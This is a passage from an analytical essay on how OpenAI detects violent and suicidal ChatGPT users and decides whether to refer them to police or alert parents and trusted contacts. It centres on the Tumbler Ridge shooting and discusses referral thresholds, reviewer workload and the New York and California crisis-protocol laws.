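| How ChatGPT responded | It refused over 1,800 prompts and recommended professional help over 500 times | It engaged with her violent fantasies |

The shooter's ChatGPT conversations may settle part of this. Owen (2026) reported in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep them secret. The conversations can't show who decided not to call the police, because that would require OpenAI's internal records.

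### Enough for a ban, not enough for a referral

OpenAI's decision to ban a user is harm detection. The company can make it by checking what the user has written on ChatGPT against its written policy, much as the moderation tool in the Raine case scored messages. The decision to refer a user to the police is a judgement about urgency, because it depends on what the user may do next. The reviewers were looking for planning that was both credible and imminent.

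There is good reason to require more evidence for a referral than for a ban, because a mistaken referral may send armed police to the user's door, while a user who is wrongly banned loses an account and can appeal.

However, it is less obvious that the extra evidence should be about time. If a missed attack is r times as bad as a needless referral, then by the same reasoning as at Cerebral, OpenAI should refer a user when the probability of an attack, p, satisfies

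p > 1 / (1 + r)

With r = 100, the threshold is about 1%. In practice it would have to be higher, because police might stop acting on referrals that were nearly always wrong. Dispatchers in Copenhagen often didn't act on alerts that were right one time in five. The formula doesn't include the date of the attack, and a likely attack in the autumn is as bad as a likely attack tomorrow.

Timing should affect the choice of response. If an attack may be months away, there is time for a second review next week, a conversation with a parent or a threat assessment by specialists. O'Leary's letter mentions no such intermediate step in June 2025. If there wasn't one, a reviewer who thought an attack was likely but distant had to choose between calling the police and closing the account.

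### The referral test before and after

OpenAI later loosened the test:

| | June 2025 | By February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a referral | Credible and imminent planning | Imminent and credible risk |
| If the user never mentions a target, means or timing | Apparently a strong reason not to refer | OpenAI may still refer |
| Who helps with difficult cases | Not stated | Mental health and behavioural experts |
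| Result for this account | Ban only | Ban and referral, according to OpenAI |

O'Leary described the new criteria on 26 February and said the change was made "several months ago". Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI didn't answer when asked for the exact date. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) repeated the criteria in April.

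"Several months" before 26 February would almost certainly be before the attack on 10 February. If so, OpenAI already had criteria under which it would have reported the June account, while its earlier decision not to report it still stood. It could have reviewed past bans under the new criteria. It evidently still had information about this account, because it reported the account to the police after the shooting.

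Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in March that OpenAI would apply the new standard to past cases. The company's spokesperson didn't specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. By 10 April, Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to OpenAI's protocols and was writing a report on them, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

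The target, means and timing that OpenAI's rule once required closely resemble the plan, means and timeframe that Crisis Text Line counsellors ask about. Counsellors can ask a texter for missing details, but OpenAI's reviewers can only read what the user has written. OpenAI was right to drop the rule, because requiring all three would miss anyone who kept one of them private.

The new test still uses the word "imminent", but OpenAI sets no limit in hours or days. OpenAI says it would now refer an account whose owner carried out an attack eight months later. Either the conversations made the danger look more urgent in June than it was, or reviewers now refer some people because the danger is serious and credible, whatever its timing. The second policy may well be better, but "imminent" would not describe it accurately.

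### A failure of urgency detection or of follow-up?

If someone tested a detector on the June 2025 account, the correct answer would depend on the time window, because the user attacked people within a year but not within seven days. OpenAI's reviewers were apparently answering something close to the seven-day question, and as far as anyone has shown, they answered it correctly. She might have been close to acting in June and then stopped, but no public evidence establishes that.

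On the facts that OpenAI admits, its failure was therefore mostly a failure to follow up. A crisis line can arrange to call back someone it judges to be in serious but not immediate danger. OpenAI's ban instead ended the conversations that might have shown a change. The company's system for catching banned users who return didn't catch this one.

OpenAI's own defence makes that lapse look worse. To rebut the claim that updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to get, the company says that ChatGPT gave her a series of safe responses and that she complained about the new version. OpenAI had banned her first account in June, so this exchange must have taken place on a later one. ChatGPT was apparently responding cautiously to someone the company had already banned for violence, and nobody connected the two accounts. The 1,800 refusals, like the 377 flags that the Raines allege, show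 that software can detect a subject many times without any person learning about it.

A simple count of warnings, which could have raised an alarm about Adam Raine, might also have misled a reviewer by then. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing, OpenAI says that her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90% after the complaint, when she said she would switch to other AI tools. Her flags on ChatGPT would probably have fallen too, which would have looked like an improvement in the months before the attack.

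The plaintiffs, however, allege that OpenAI's investigators recognised a credible threat and recommended calling the police. If that is true, the investigators judged the conversations well enough, and a better detector would not have changed the outcome, because the failure lay in who made the final decision.

Nobody has yet shown that a call to the police in June would have prevented the attack in February. Officers might have found no crime and left. But they could have combined the report with anything else they knew about her, which OpenAI could not do. A follow-up also didn't have to start with the police. According to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026), the judge described a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health difficulties. OpenAI had no system for alerting parents at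 that time.

### More than 200 referrals

From July to September 2026, OpenAI reported users to the authorities more than 200 times, or a little over twice a day, and said these referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. OpenAI also didn't say how many accounts its staff had reviewed.

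Without that number, the same 200 referrals could come from very different systems. Here are three imaginary quarters:

| Accounts reviewed | Real threats among them | Referrals | Real threats referred | Sensitivity of the review | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 | 200 | 120 | 80% | 60% |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 12% | 60% |
| 50,000 | 150 | 200 | 30 | 20% | 15% |

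In the first row, reviewers refer one account in five and find most of the threats. In the second, they refer one in 250, and 880 people who pose a real threat get at most a ban. Police would see no difference between these two quarters, because 60% of the referrals they received would be right in both. The third row has the same referral rate as the second, but most of the referrals are wrong.

To estimate sensitivity, OpenAI would need the number of accounts reviewed, but it would also need to learn what the police found and check a sample of the accounts it didn't refer. Even then, the estimate would leave out threats that the software didn't flag.

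OpenAI supports its claim with links to two news reports. One is about a farmer in Brazil whom police accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. Police held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators received what he wrote but not ChatGPT's replies. Those dates put the arrest around 20 June, so OpenAI made this referral in the second quarter and it isn't one of the 200. The other report is about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

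For comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter. American law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material, whether or not a child is in immediate danger. The difference partly reflects how common each kind of content is, but it also shows how many reports can result from a duty to report a whole category of content. The same page lists 28 emergency requests for data from governments. In those cases an authority approached OpenAI first, so the requests don't measure how well the company detects threats.

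OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. It hasn't committed to publishing the number of accounts reviewed or its error rates.

### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced parental controls in autumn 2025. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the parent can change some settings but can't read the teenager's conversations. If OpenAI's software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, the company may notify the parent by email, text message and phone notification. The alert includes only the information needed to keep the teenager safe.

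Since July 2026, linked parents also get an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). An intermediate step like this seems to have been missing in June 2025. The danger doesn't have to be imminent, and a parent may know whether there are weapons in the house or whether the child has made threats before. However, the alert works only if the family linked the accounts beforehand. Involving a parent may also be unsafe. The victims at Tumbler Ridge included the shooter's mother, and for some teenagers the parent may be the danger, as in cases of abuse.

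Constantin reports that OpenAI is also working on alerts to parents when it pauses a teenager's account for repeated talk of violence. These would warn parents earlier than a ban would.

### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) extends alerts to adults who choose to have them:

1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings. That person has a week to accept the invitation.
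2. OpenAI's software flags a conversation in which the user may be discussing self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
3. ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
4. A small team of trained reviewers examines the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers agree that there may be a serious safety concern, the contact gets a brief message by email, text or app notification.

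The message says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks the contact to check in, and links to expert advice. It contains no details or transcripts of the chat.

The trigger for Trusted Contact is a "serious safety concern", which describes severity but doesn't require the harm to be imminent. That seems right, because a friend who checks in a week before a crisis may do more good than one who checks in during it. A mistaken message also does far less harm than a mistaken police visit, so OpenAI can reasonably require less evidence for it than for a police referral.

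But the contact also has to decide how fast to act, and the message as OpenAI describes it doesn't help much with that. Someone who reads it at eleven at night can't tell whether to drive over right away or call in the morning. The reviewer will often have a better idea of how urgent the situation is. Adding "please try to reach them tonight" would reveal very little about the conversation and could change what the contact does.

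Telling the user first gives them a chance to ask for help themselves and keeps the alert from coming as a betrayal. But it also gives up to an hour's notice to someone who doesn't want to be stopped. Users can remove their contact at any time, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't say whether removing the contact during the review cancels the alert.

The hour is a target for the review, and OpenAI hasn't published how long reviews take. After the review, the contact still has to see the message and reach the user. If the review takes 50 minutes, the contact sees the message 30 minutes later and getting through takes another 20, the user has waited an hour and 40 minutes. That is fast enough for a person with a plan for tomorrow evening, but not for someone who has taken an overdose. OpenAI relies on ChatGPT to direct such a user to emergency services. The contact may also fail to get through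 at all, as clinicians at Sona did with 99 of the 172 people they tried to reach.

Few users may know the feature exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account, and ChatGPT never mentioned Trusted Contact. When she asked about it in a voice conversation, the chatbot suggested she was thinking of a different app. OpenAI said the feature doesn't yet work with voice and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. The company called adoption good but gave no numbers. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, thinks it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency.

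### 71 reviews an hour

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million people a week showed signs of possible suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT. If the software sent 1% of them to human review, the reviewers would receive 12,000 cases a week, or about 71 an hour, day and night.

If each case takes ten minutes, one reviewer can handle six an hour, and OpenAI would need 12 on duty at all times. If each person reviews for 30 hours a week, that requires about 67 staff. Sending all 1.2 million people to review would require about 6,700. That would be expensive but conceivable for a company of OpenAI's size, though strangers would then read the most private conversations of more than a million people every week.

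Trusted Contact applies only to people who have signed up, so its load is smaller and depends on an adoption rate that OpenAI keeps to itself:

| Share of these users with a contact | Reviews an hour if 1% go to review | Reviews an hour if 10% go to review |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 71 | 714 |
| 10% | 7 | 71 |
| 1% | 0.7 | 7 |

The average also understates the load during the busiest hours. Suppose 143 cases an hour arrive for four hours each night and 57 an hour during the rest of the day, which still averages 71. Twelve reviewers can handle 72 an hour. After one hour of the night peak, a new case waits about an hour, so the reviewers miss their target. After four hours, 284 cases are waiting and a new one waits nearly four hours. Once the peak ends, the reviewers reduce the backlog by only 15 cases an hour, so clearing it takes about 19 hours, almost until the next peak begins.

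OpenAI could hire more reviewers for the night shift. It could also have reviewers take the most urgent cases first, which requires the same kind of ranking that Crisis Text Line uses for its queue.

The choice of which 1% to review matters even more than the order. Crisis Text Line's figures imply that roughly 15% of texters with suicidal thoughts are at imminent risk. If the same share applied to the 1.2 million, 180,000 people a week would be at imminent risk, and 12,000 reviews could reach at most 7% of them. The true share may be much lower, since people who text a crisis line have already decided they need help. If it were 1%, 12,000 reviews could reach everyone at imminent risk, but only if the detector made no mistakes. A detector that recognised only the subject of suicide would choose people almost at random with respect to urgency, and about 120 of the 12,000 would be at imminent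 risk.

### Privacy, police and people who stop confiding

Privacy is the most general objection to outside alerts. People tell ChatGPT things that they have told nobody else, and many don't expect an employee to read them. OpenAI replies that it limits reviewers' access and that alerts to parents and contacts contain no transcripts. This addresses concerns about what a friend will learn better than concerns about what the company's staff will read. Trusted Contact asks for consent in advance, when the user is probably calm enough to think about it, but users whom OpenAI refers to the police have no such choice.

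정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, presents a Korean lawyer's view that a company may face a negligence claim if it doesn't report a user and a privacy claim if it does. The lawyer adds that a company that looks for danger may bear more responsibility than one that doesn't. That is a bad incentive, since the easiest way to avoid a duty to warn would be to switch off the detector. A clear legal rule on when to report could help by giving companies that followed it a defence against both claims.

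Contact with the police can itself do harm. The Brazilian farmer lost 54 days of freedom before any trial, which may have protected a child or been a serious injustice. Someone in a mental health crisis may react badly to officers at the door, and the fear of a visit already puts some Americans off calling 988. OpenAI partly addresses this risk by using police referrals for danger to others and sending self-harm alerts to parents and chosen contacts. But a frightened friend who can't get an answer may call the police anyway, with less information than OpenAI's reviewer had.

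The third objection is that people may stop confiding in ChatGPT. Suppose that reviewers send an alert in a quarter of the 12,000 weekly cases, or 3,000. If the prospect of an alert led 1% of the 1.2 million to keep their suicidal thoughts to themselves, that would be 12,000 people, four for every alert sent. Whether alerts would still do more good than harm depends on how much an alert helps and how much confiding in ChatGPT helps. The Raines would say that confiding in it did their son great harm. The loss would also be hard to see, because people who stop writing about suicide disappear from the detector's statistics, so its measured sensitivity wouldn't fall and might even rise.

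Making the alerts optional is a good reply to this, because anyone who would be put off can choose not to sign up. Some evidence suggests that people at risk want the choice. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, told NPR that members of her peer support groups had asked for a way to name someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But those people had already talked to others about suicide. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden and may not want to involve anyone. The most isolated people are also the least likely to have someone to name.

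Some critics object mainly to companies setting their own rules for alerts, rather than to the alerts themselves. Eby said companies can't be trusted to choose their own reporting thresholds when they face no consequences for failing to meet them. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that the only people checking the safety systems are those who profit from the product. The Tumbler Ridge case supports them on one point, since outsiders didn't learn how OpenAI had applied its threshold to this account until after people had died.

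### Crisis-protocol laws in New York and California

Two American states have laws on what a companion chatbot must do when a user mentions suicide. Both define such chatbots broadly enough that the laws could well cover ChatGPT, at least for users who treat it as a confidant.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Trigger | The user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
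| What must follow | A notice that refers the user to a crisis service | A notice that refers the user to a crisis service |
| Human review | Not required | Not required |
| Alert to anyone else | Not required | Not required |
| Time limit for getting help | None | None |

California's law, Senate Bill 243, also requires operators to have a protocol that prevents the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to publish the protocol's details. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. In New York, the attorney general enforces the law.

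In both states, the subject of the message triggers the duty. An operator can meet this part of the law by showing the same notice to a user who mentions suicidal thoughts from ten years ago and to one who plans to attempt suicide tonight. ChatGPT gave Adam Raine more than 100 such referrals, by OpenAI's count. The one interval the laws set in hours is for reminding users that they aren't talking to a human. New York requires this reminder at least every three hours, and California requires the same for users the operator knows are minors.

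From July 2027, operators in California must also report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots gave. The law doesn't require them to report how many users needed a referral, so this figure will have the same weakness as OpenAI's 200 police referrals. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but they don't have to measure how soon someone may act.

Neither state's crisis protocol covers threats to other people, so neither would have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account. Canadian privacy law didn't require it either. Eby wants a national minimum threshold for reports to the police, and British Columbia's attorney general has proposed changes to the Criminal Code. A threshold based on imminent risk would need to state how many hours or days count as imminent, and what a company should do about a user who seems dangerous but not within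 that time.
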